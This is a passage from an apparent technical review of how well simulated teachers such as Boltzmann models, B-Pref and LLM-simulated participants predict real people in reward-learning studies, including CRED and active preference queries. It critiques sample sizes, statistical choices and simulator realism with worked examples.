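In *CRED*, Yi-Shiuan Tung and colleagues had people compare trajectories instead of giving demonstrations. The method combines counterfactual reasoning and environment design, which give it its name.

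The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a route and the distance it covers on asphalt. The learner keeps a belief about the weights and updates it after each answer using the Boltzmann formula, with β left at 1. To choose a question, the learner runs one search inside another.

The inner search works in a fixed environment. It draws sets of weights from the belief, keeps those that differ most from one another, and computes the best trajectory under each. These trajectories are the counterfactuals, showing what the robot would do if each set of weights were the true one. The search then returns the pair with the highest information gain:

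gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w),

where H is entropy, in bits, and w is a set of weights. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be unpredictable even to someone who knew the person's weights, because the two trajectories are almost equally good. The gain is therefore highest when people with different weights would give different answers and each would answer confidently.

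The outer search runs the inner search in one environment after another and fits a statistical model to the gains found so far. It next tries an environment where the predicted gain is high or very uncertain. When the search ends, the person sees the best pair from the best environment.

The rug example has two candidate rewards, so the inner search returns the short route and the detour. The table shows what the outer search can add by changing the maze when β = 1 and the odds that the rug matters are even.

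| Maze | Short route, rug harmless | Short route, rug matters | Detour | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | 9 | 0.30 bits |
| Rug twice as long | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.50 bits |
| Rug twice as long, longer detour | 10 | 4 | 7 | 0.72 bits |

In the last maze, one route is better by 3 whichever reward is true, so a Boltzmann person would rarely pick the wrong one.

### CRED with simulated users and with people

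Tung and colleagues first tested CRED with ten simulated users whose weights differed widely. They give the Boltzmann formula for the learner but don't state whether the simulated users also made mistakes. The score was the correlation between the learned and true rewards. CRED's final average was 0.998 in Lunar Lander, where it chose the wind strength. It was 0.979 in a tabletop task, where a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table and CRED chose the object positions. It was 0.906 in a navigation task, where CRED chose the road surfaces along a delivery robot's shortest route.

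The researchers also replaced the outer search with domain randomisation, drawing the same number of environments at random. CRED beat every randomised version except one, which combined random environments with random rollouts and was competitive with CRED in navigation. A random rollout is a trajectory generated by random actions, whereas each of CRED's trajectories is the best under some reward.

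Twenty-five people from a university campus then answered six questions per task with each of three methods: CRED, random rollouts in random environments, and an older method that shows variations on the learner's current estimate of the best behaviour. The instructions were to avoid passing over electronics in the tabletop task and to avoid asphalt roads in navigation, where grass was allowed but might use more energy. The table gives medians, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of participants) in brackets.

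| Measure | CRED | Random rollouts in random environments | Variations on the current best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, tabletop | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Correlation, navigation | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |
| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |

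CRED scored 0.97 with people and 0.979 in simulation on the tabletop, and 0.78 with people and 0.906 in simulation in navigation. These scores are not directly comparable, because people answered only six questions per task. In simulation, CRED passed 0.95 within ten questions on the tabletop. It needed around 16 in navigation, presumably to level off rather than to reach 0.95, since its final average there was below that. The lower score with people in navigation could therefore come from stopping early.

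The rewards also differed. The simulated users had ten different sets of weights, while every participant had the same goal, which they heard in words rather than numbers. The researchers scored the navigation answers against weights of −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 for each of the other two surfaces. If all the features varied equally widely, a learner that penalized only asphalt would reach a correlation of 0.91. The same calculation for electronics on the tabletop gives 0.89. A goal dominated by one feature may be easier to learn than most of the simulated users' goals.

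Finally, the simulated figures are means, while the human figures are medians. If 20 people scored 0.97 and five scored 0.20, the median would be 0.97 and the mean 0.82. The tabletop results did include a few outliers for both CRED and random rollouts. A fair comparison would give simulated users the instructed weights, stop after six questions and use the same type of average for both groups, but Tung and colleagues don't report one.

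### The order of the methods changed

In navigation, CRED outperformed random rollouts only with real participants, by a statistically significant 0.21. A researcher who had seen only the simulation results could reasonably have chosen random rollouts for that task and skipped CRED's search.

A likely reason is that the random rollouts didn't have to reach the goal. According to Tung and colleagues, this made their features more varied but made them harder for people to interpret. The instructed reward may have made the problem worse, because it penalises distance and bad surfaces but gives no reward for arriving. With the weights above, a route that stops after 4 units of paved road scores −4.4, and one that reaches the customer after 10 units scores −11. A simulated user prefers the first, but a person who expects the robot to complete its delivery may prefer the second, which the learner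 would interpret as a preference for long routes.

The number of questions may also have contributed, since random rollouts could have been behind after six questions in simulation too. But participants rated CRED's pairs as easier to choose between, which supports the explanation based on difficulty.

On the tabletop, median accuracy was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random rollouts, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. The test ranked participants by the size of the difference between their two scores, so a few large reversals could offset many smaller gains. For example, if 21 people scored 0.2 higher with CRED and four scored much lower, the p-value would be about 0.07 before correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers suggest that the outliers may not have followed the instructions. It is also possible that a few people misread one or two of the six pairs, which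 could have lowered their accuracy considerably.

The study can't show how much of CRED's lead came from designing the environments. CRED differed from random rollouts in both its environments and its trajectories, and better trajectories alone might have produced the whole lead. Comparing CRED with its inner search run in random environments would settle this. Tung and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, where CRED did better.

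*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) also relies on simulation for this kind of test, replacing active sampling with random sampling while keeping the rest of the method fixed. It includes a separate user study to capture effects that a rule-based simulation leaves out.

### Which kinds of difficulty does a simulation include?

A question is hard for a simulated teacher only if the program makes it hard. For a Boltzmann teacher, a question is hard only when the two options have similar rewards. A teacher that always picks the better option would choose correctly even between two routes that no person could tell apart.

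Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed how people's difficulty telling options apart can affect the choice of question. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, asking a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the person can't see the difference.

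A popular method called volume removal tends to choose such questions. It picks the question whose answer should rule out the most of the learner's current belief. For a comparison, the score is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) and P(B) are the learner's probabilities for the two answers. This score is highest, at 0.50, whenever both answers are equally likely, even if the options are identical. In the original rug maze, showing the same route twice would score 0.50, while comparing the short route with the detour would score 0.49. Information gain gives the duplicate 0 bits and the real comparison 0.30 bits.

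Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in four simulated tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes. Information gain also did better with real participants. Fifteen people tried simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 tried a task with a real robot arm, each answering 15 questions from each method in mixed order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

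But both methods choose their questions, so the user study shows only that one selection rule suits people better than another. It had no random baseline to test whether choosing questions works better than asking them at random.

The simulation probably worked here because the difficulty came from near-ties, which the Boltzmann formula accounts for. Later studies confirm that people struggle with near-ties. *DAPPER* (2025) gave participants a target so that each comparison had a correct answer. They judged around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the pairs differed enough. *CLARIFY* (2025) reports the same pattern for differences in reward, and its method for avoiding ambiguous pairs led to clearer and more accurate answers from people.

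A simulation can also let users decline to choose. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. With δ = 1, a simulated user gives this answer 46% of the time when the rewards are equal, 38% when they differ by 1, and 1.5% when they differ by 5. A δ of about 1.4 would raise the rate for equal rewards to 60%.

These additions would not have predicted the trouble with random rollouts in CRED's study, because none of them makes a wandering route hard to judge when its reward is clearly lower or higher. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person.

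People also skip questions and take longer over some than others, which can change how methods compare. In *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022), participants answered comparison questions about football data. Choosing items that the current model placed close together gave about the same accuracy as choosing at random. But participants often skipped the random questions, so the random method needed more questions to collect the same number of answers, which tired people more. A simulated teacher that answers every question immediately would have shown little difference between these two methods. An active method based on information gain still did best overall.

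Explanations can also help people but not a scripted teacher, which would give the same answers with or without them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a user study in which some participants, before answering ten chosen questions, read a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers expected this to make the questions easier to answer and the learned reward more accurate.

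### Chosen questions against random ones

Three sets of experiments compare chosen and random questions directly, with both simulated and real respondents.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), ten people taught a robot a version of mini-golf. Each person assigned scores to eight targets. The robot had no information about the targets' scores or positions, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Its reward model was a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that can peak anywhere in the range.

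In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), people ranked six trajectories at a time and the learner had to infer two rewards from the mixed answers. In Lunar Lander, each participant received a random instruction for each ranking, either to land softly or to stay in the air. In the other task, two people with their own preferences took turns ranking clips of a robot putting a banana on a shelf.

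In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) had a robot learn how to serve a drink from people who marked on a scale how much better one of two trajectories was than the other.

| Study | People | Answers per method | Chosen against random, simulated | Chosen against random, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, mini-golf | 10 | 15 comparisons | Learned faster in two other tasks | Accuracy 0.74 against 0.62 |
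| *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Lunar Lander | 24 | 15 rankings | About 35% fewer questions needed | About 35% fewer questions needed |
| *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, shelves | 26, in 13 pairs | 15 rankings | About 25% fewer questions needed | About 10% fewer questions needed |
| Bıyık, serving a drink | 18 | 10 scale answers | In a driving task, closer to the true weights (0.86 against 0.75) | Predicted new answers better (p < 0.001) |

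Choosing the questions helped in every row, but some of the margins are small. The mini-golf study measured accuracy on five further questions per person, or 50 in all. Accuracy was 0.74 with chosen questions and 0.62 with random ones, which is 37 correct predictions versus 31, a difference of six. Participants' ratings of the robot's final shot also support the benefit of choosing questions, at 6.9 out of 9 with chosen questions and 5.1 with random ones.

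The same study tested chosen questions with a simpler reward model, a weighted sum of speed and angle. This learner's accuracy was 0.62, no better than the flexible model's with random questions, and people rated its final shot at only 3.4. A weighted sum is always highest at the edge of the range, so the learner kept asking about extreme shots and could not aim for a target in the middle. Choosing the questions did not make up for a model that could not represent what people wanted. The study didn't try random questions with the simpler model, so we can't tell whether choosing the questions made the results worse.

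Bıyık's drink study suggests that knowing the reward better doesn't always improve the robot's behaviour much. In the simulated driving task, random questions led to 97% of the best possible reward and chosen questions to 100%. With people, chosen questions clearly improved predictions, but participants' ratings of the robot's behaviour were only just higher (p ≈ 0.05).

The rankings study comes closest to a direct comparison, because simulated and real respondents faced the same two tasks and the same number of questions. In Lunar Lander, choosing the questions saved as many with real respondents as with simulated ones. In the shelf task, the saving fell from about four questions in 15 with simulated respondents to one or two with real ones. With people, chosen questions led to significantly faster learning early on, but chosen and random questions gave similar results by the end.

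The researchers attribute this to an easy task with few differences between trajectories. But simulated users given the same task still showed a saving of about 25%. Real preferences about shelves may have been simpler than the simulation's randomly drawn weights, so even random questions would soon reveal them. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 13 pairs of people.

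### Can the advantage disappear altogether?

Chosen queries have also failed with people outside robotics. In 1992, Lang and Baum reported an attempt to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by having the algorithm generate images for people to label. It tended to generate images on the boundary between two digits, such as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People could not label these reliably, and the attempt failed. An error-free scripted teacher would have labelled every blur, making the queries look very informative.

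*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) compared several ways of asking people about their preferences, first with a language model playing the person and then with real people. The methods that did better with simulated users also tended to do better with people in the content and email tasks, but not in the moral reasoning task. The simulated users were not Boltzmann demonstrators, but the result shows that a simulation can rank methods correctly for one task but not for another.

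None of the robot studies above found that random questions did significantly better with people than chosen ones, which is some evidence that active selection still helps when people replace simulated respondents. But the researchers were testing their own methods, and a method that lost to random questions in its user study would be less likely to be published. Some user studies also don't compare chosen questions with random ones. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), for example, reports a user study designed mainly to show that the method could learn different people's preferences from noisy answers.

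Simulation results also influence which methods researchers test with people. The rankings study left out volume removal because it had done worse than random questions in simulation. Tung and colleagues left out the older method with randomised environments because randomisation had made little difference to it in simulation. Both decisions kept participants' sessions shorter. But if a simulation wrongly ranks a method last, as it might when the method's questions are unusually easy for people, a user study that excludes the method cannot correct the mistake.

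## Can a more realistic simulated person stand in for participants?

People in CRED's study had trouble judging wandering routes, but its simulated users did not. One response is to build a simulated person who has trouble with the same things people do. The simplest attempts add invented mistakes to a scripted teacher, which requires no human data, while the most ambitious fit a program to thousands of recorded human actions.

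### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021, tests preference-learning methods on scripted teachers with five kinds of imperfection. Every teacher starts from a known reward. The table applies each teacher's rule to two clips with rewards of 10 and 9, using settings chosen for illustration.

| Teacher | Rule | Answer for clips worth 10 and 9 |
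|---|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Boltzmann formula | With β = 1, picks the better clip 73% of the time |
| Myopic | Multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H − t), with γ below 1 | Depends on when the rewards arrive |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer with probability ε | With ε = 0.1, picks the better clip 90% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a threshold | With a threshold of 12, gives no answer |
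| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their rewards differ by less than a threshold | With a threshold of 2, calls them equal |

The myopic teacher gives most weight to the end of a clip. Suppose one four-step clip earns 3 on its first step, and another earns 1 on each of its last two. The first clip is better, 3 to 2, but with γ = 0.8 the myopic teacher values them at 1.5 and 1.8 and picks the second.

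These teachers make a simulated test less circular. If a learner assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, its model predicts almost no mistakes when two clips differ by 5, but the mistaken teacher still gets 10% of those comparisons wrong. A learner that fails with this teacher will probably fail with careless people too.

It is unconfirmed whether B-Pref's error rates came from measurements of people. A single error rate probably wouldn't fit real people, because *DAPPER*'s participants struggled with clips that were nearly tied and made no mistakes once the clips differed enough. None of the five rules would make a simulated person find a wandering route confusing, either.

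Researchers still test methods with invented mistakes. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite B-Pref's paper when they say that people's labels are noisy. Their method sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and learns one reward per group from "good" or "bad" labels. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with various amounts of what they call injected human noise. Pooling labels within a group averages out independent mistakes but not mistakes the whole group shares, so a test with independent mistakes would favor this method.

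### Measuring β

To replace an invented error rate with a measured one, researchers can tell a person exactly what to aim for and see how well they do it. Ghosal and colleagues did this to estimate β. They gave the person a known reward, collected responses, and chose the β that made those responses most likely:

fitted β = the β that maximises Σ log P(response | known reward, β).

Suppose someone chooses 20 times between routes worth 10 and 9, and picks the better one 15 times. The fitted β is log(15/5), or 1.10. If they had picked it all 20 times, the fitted β would be infinite.

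In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues used four known rewards and five responses for each. With Boltzmann demonstrators, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the learner did about as well as one given the true β. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the demonstrator was very noisy.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In the rug example, one mistaken detour leaves a learner that assumes β = 0.1 almost undecided, so a few more walks can put it right, but makes a learner that assumes β = 5 almost certain of the wrong reward. In general, when a choice falls short of the best option by some amount of true reward,

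P(choice | true reward, β) ≤ exp(−β × shortfall),

so each mistake counts against the truth exponentially more as β rises. When the simulated person made few mistakes, a low β did little damage to the learner's final plan, although it did make the estimated reward less accurate.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe with a perfect demonstrator, because the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. If the true rewards are 10 for the short route and 9 for the detour, a perfect person takes the short route. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 73% under the true reward but 99% under a reward that values the detour at only 5, so the wrong reward fits better. Both rewards lead to the same plan in this maze, which may be why the simulations showed so little harm,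 but they could lead to different plans in another maze.

A fitted β also helped with some demonstrators whose behaviour doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula. One simulated demonstrator was short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a route. On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is random behaviour, the learner's regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the exact model of both biases.

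Fitting β did not help when the demonstrator was optimistic, meaning it overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist changed from one reward to another, so a value measured on known rewards did not carry over to an unknown one. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann formula fitted the behaviour about equally poorly under every candidate reward, so the learner could not identify the true one. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, strong optimism had made rewards easiest to infer, but their learner had the correct model of that optimism.

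A close fit did not guarantee good learning either. For a very short-sighted demonstrator, the fitted β hardly varied between rewards and the formula closely matched the behaviour. But it did so under nearly every reward, and the learner using it still did worse than one with the exact model.

### Seven people and a slippery maze

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Participants saw a grid of coloured squares and a list of what each colour was worth. Each person gave five demonstrations and answered five comparison questions for each of five such lists.

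The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The game ran at six steps per second, and anyone who didn't press a key in time kept moving in their last direction. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each route were on each colour.

To test the learner on one reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's responses for the other four. Fitting β gave better results than assuming β = 1 when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no significant difference when it used comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose between requesting a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001). A learner that assumes β = 1 for both can't account for this person's demonstrations being much less reliable than their comparisons.

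The design favoured this result, because the researchers had built in a large difference between the two kinds of feedback. The study produced 35 trials, five from each of seven people, and the standard errors were calculated as if all 35 were independent. If the significance tests were too, the p-values may be too small. The effect of setting β to 1 also depends on the scale of the reward, so some of the benefit may have arisen because 1 was a poor choice for this game.

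The advice to err on the low side when β is uncertain applies to interpreting responses, and it can backfire when the learner also chooses the questions. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for both underrated the comparisons, and using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference. In another simulation, the learner assumed 10 for every type of response, but the true values were all 1 or lower. Using the correct values then mattered more for interpreting responses than for choosing questions.

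### A β that depends on the question

The learner used each of the seven participants' β values to interpret that person's responses, but Ghosal and colleagues did not build simulated people from those values. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) had already built simulated people from participant data. Its program learned how people want a car to drive. After each comparison of two trajectories, people also named the feature that mattered most, such as speed or distance to other cars.

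A pilot study with a few people estimated each person's preferences and then fitted β to that person's answers to new questions. The average β was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when they also answered the feature questions. If two trajectories differ by 1 in reward, someone with a β of 1.6 picks the better one 83% of the time, compared with 99.6% for someone with a β of 5.65.

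Basu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The new method chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which may be easier to compare. Participants also felt that naming the feature helped them compare, giving this an average rating of 6 out of 7. Either way, β depended on the question as well as the person. A simulator that reuses the β from random questions for carefully chosen ones could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate how often people make mistakes.

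In the pilot, Basu and colleagues had to estimate what their participants wanted, and any error in those estimates would look like noise in the answers and lower the fitted β. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people the reward.

They then simulated users with rounded versions of the measured β values, about 2 and 5 for the comparisons. One caption assigns these values to the wrong methods, probably by mistake. For the feature questions they used 2.5, which is cautious given the pilot's 3.8. They ran each method 100 times on each of 20 sets of preferences, and asking about features led to faster learning. The learner used the same β values as the simulated users, so this simulation was again well-specified.

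Ten people then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new driving situations, they chose between the trajectories that the two learned rewards produced, and preferred the one from the feature questions 74% of the time. The simulation with the measured β and an earlier one with users who never made mistakes had both predicted that the feature questions would do better, so the study can't show that measuring β improved the prediction.

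In one case, a more realistic model of the user made learning worse. Basu and colleagues let simulated users say "I don't know" when no feature stood out. For one set of preferences, the learner assigned a probability of 0.6 to rewards close to the truth when users had to answer every question, and at least 0.8 when they could skip. When the learner also accounted for skipping in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspect that their selection rule, volume removal, worked badly with the new model, so the more realistic model may have exposed a fault in how the learner chose questions.

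### Learning the bias from data

A single number can't describe every kind of mistake, so some researchers have tried to learn how a person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour, including biases, from a maze and a reward. Running the network in reverse then gives the reward that best explains a new demonstration.

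Behaviour alone can't separate a person's biases from their reward. Someone who always walks round a rug may dislike it and plan well, or may like it and plan as badly as possible. Both kinds of person would take the same route in every maze, so more demonstrations don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that for any reward, some way of planning reproduces the observed behaviour.

Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. They also tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the learner has the true rewards for some of the mazes or that the person plans nearly optimally. Under the first assumption, the network learned the planning style from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Under the second, the researchers trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the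 planning style and the rewards together.

They tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators, half of them with Boltzmann noise, in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. The scores below are the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the scores when an exact calculation for an optimal demonstrator replaces the neural network.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact, assumes optimal |
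|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Boltzmann, gives in to nearby temptations | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

Learning the bias scored higher on average than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. The results for noise-free demonstrators support this conclusion, since the exact calculation scored higher than either learned version even for a short-sighted person. Across all 12 demonstrators, though, the learned versions scored 15 to 18 points higher because the exact calculation didn't account for noise. The comparison didn't include an exact calculation that assumed Boltzmann noise, which would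 have been a stronger baseline.

The network depended on the assumption of near-optimal planning. Without it or any known rewards, the network earned 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet the same network was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. The exact calculation predicted only 26% but earned 98% of the reward. Mazes often offer several equally good moves, which makes actions hard to predict, but the results still show that a program can predict behaviour well while being wrong about what the person wants.

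None of this involved people. The method used 8,000 demonstrations, each covering what the demonstrator would do on every square, which is more data than real participants could supply. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution avoids needing that much data by assuming that people have habits, but someone still has to choose how strong to make them.

### A simulator built from records of people

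Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (*Q-OIL*, 2026) collected data from people before building their simulator. They studied interventions, in which someone watches a robot learn and takes over when it goes wrong. Eight people familiar with steering robots each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them from interventions.

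Earlier simulators typically had the person step in whenever the robot chose a bad action. To test whether real people do this, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate program on each task and used its estimate of future reward to judge every moment in the recordings. Just before an intervention, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress over the previous steps had stalled or reversed. The recruits may have been told to look for this, since the researchers describe them as intervening when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. If so, the finding partly reflects how well they followed instructions.

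The corrections were also poor. After a typical human correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal. Still, corrections were better than the robot's planned action in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

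The new simulator intervenes with high probability when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold, and with low probability otherwise. The researchers chose k and the threshold to match the human data, and used the same values for every person and task. The corrections come from a half-trained robot program that succeeds 50% to 70% of the time.

They checked the simulator in two ways. The first was to predict when people would intervene in recordings held out from the main analysis.

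| Simulator | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Reacts to bad actions | 11% | 45% |
| Reacts to slow progress | 18% | 61% |

Progress was the best of the three signals, but more than four out of five predicted interventions never happened. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe choosing the simulator's settings on held-out data. If they used the same recordings to choose the settings and to score the simulator, the scores are slightly too high.

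For the second check, four people supervised six learning methods on two of the tasks, in 48 runs. The six methods ranked in the same order with the progress-based simulator as with the human supervisors, but not with the other two simulators. The simulator that reacts to bad actions favoured a method that copies corrections, and the one that intervenes at random favoured a method that adds corrections to the robot's other training data.

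Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But this is only one ranking, and the order of two of the methods means little because both failed to learn with human supervisors. The tasks also appear to be among those used for the original recordings, although the robot's starting position now varied. The result suggests that a simulator can rank methods correctly while predicting individual decisions poorly. It doesn't show that the ranking would hold for an unfamiliar task, or for people who have never steered a robot.

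### Language models as participants

A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so researchers can ask one to play the participant without collecting new data. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran nearly the same experiment with people and with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. A program summarised articles, and the participant edited each summary to suit an audience such as young children or busy managers. Two versions of the program tried to learn the participant's style from the edits, and a third did not.

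With GPT-4o as the participant, both learning versions beat the non-learning one after one edit and then stopped improving. With people, one learning version did not improve significantly from the first summary to the last. The other did, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the participants in that group seemed tired and mostly deleted sentences. They conclude that learning the style was worthwhile in the simulation but did not justify the extra computation with people.

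GPT-4o edited more diligently and consistently than people did. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. It also rewrote summaries that were already suitable, until the researchers had it decide first whether a summary needed editing. Consistent, heavy editing makes a style easy to learn. The experiment also came close to an inverse crime, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries, inferred the preferences and played the participant.

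The human results are weak evidence about the methods because only 30 participants remained in the analysis, split into three groups of 8 to 13. Of 76 recruits, 64 finished, and the researchers excluded 18 of those for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Newer models might also imitate people better, but the moral reasoning task in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* showed a similar mismatch.

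### Predicting people in a new maze

Environment design searches for mazes unlike those in which anyone has watched people, so a simulator has to predict what people do in environments it was not fitted on, including the ones the design method picks. In the hidden-path example, moving the wall raised the rate of oversights from 5% to 40%. A simulator fitted on the original maze would still predict about 5% if it did not represent what people can see, and the design method would then accept a maze that misleads the learner.

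None of these studies ran that test with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues came closest by varying the robot's starting position. Ghosal and colleagues held out a reward but kept the same kind of grid, and Shah and colleagues moved the walls but used simulated demonstrators.

The test also requires researchers to tell participants which reward to pursue. Otherwise a simulator could pass by combining the wrong reward with the wrong way of planning, which is how Shah and colleagues' network predicted behaviour in new mazes. With the reward fixed, a wrong prediction points to a fault in the model of how people plan, see or move. The test would still need participants in some of the designed mazes, so even a good simulator could reduce the number of people in a study but not replace them entirely.

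## What would a convincing test with human participants require?

The hardest problem is that researchers can't observe a real person's true reward, and asking people what they want only partly solves this. Chan and colleagues imagine collecting pairs of behaviours and rewards from participants, then testing whether a learner can predict the reward from the behaviour. The experimenters would first have to infer each person's reward from what they did or said. If the experimenters misunderstood the person's biases, they could get the reward wrong and never find out.

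Researchers can work around this by giving participants a reward to pursue, predicting choices the learner has not seen, or asking people to judge the resulting behaviour.

### Scoring a reward that nobody can observe

With an instructed reward, the experimenters know which reward the algorithm should recover. Participants might read that reaching the exit earns 10 points and each square of rug they cross loses 3, and receive one cent per point. The experimenters can then calculate regret and correlation as they would in simulation.

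The payment has to outweigh people's other reasons for choosing a route. Suppose the detour earns one point more than the short route but takes five seconds longer. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, those five seconds are worth 1.7 cents, so the short route is the better choice if a point pays less than that. The learner would infer from this choice that the rug hardly matters, and the experimenters would count that inference as an error. Giving every round a fixed length removes the problem, because nobody gains by finishing early.

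Participants also need to be told the reward in numbers. *CRED*'s participants were told that the robot should avoid passing over electronics, but the scoring used weights of −2 for each point of the route above electronics, −1 for length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. A participant who took the instruction literally would add three units of length to avoid one point above a laptop, which is a mistake under those weights. If a participant cared five times as much about electronics as about length, and not at all about fruit or accessories, a learner that recovered their reward perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.96 with the reward used for scoring. This assumes that the features vary independently and equally widely.

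Telling participants the reward, even in exact numbers, can't show whether the learner would discover what people want in ordinary life. It also adds a source of error, because participants can forget which colour loses them 3 points.

Researchers can withhold some of a person's choices from the learner and count how many the learned reward predicts. Participants need no instructions for this, so it can test their own preferences. However, a wrong reward can still predict the trips of someone who always overlooks a hidden path, so some withheld choices should come from mazes where every path is visible.

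Researchers should also repeat some questions, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Someone who gives their usual answer to a two-way question 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time. No learner can expect to predict more than 90% of this person's answers, so a score of 85% would be close to the limit.

Asking participants to judge the resulting robots comes closest to the purpose of reward learning. Each participant watches robots trained on each method's learned reward, without knowing which method produced which robot, and picks the better one. Their judgments can catch failures that an automatic score misses. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 451 real people replaced the simulated users in a benchmark for AI agents, across 165 tasks. The benchmark's automatic pass-or-fail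 score was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived.

But people can judge only the behaviour they see, so their verdict in one maze may not hold in another.

An instructed reward is the best main measure for comparing people with Boltzmann demonstrators, because both can be scored the same way. Held-out choices and verdicts would suit a later study of people's own preferences.

### Tasks optimised on models, then tried on people

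Some researchers have already used a model of people to choose a task and then given that task to real participants. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this to steer people's choices. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and was designed to make people choose one particular square as often as possible.

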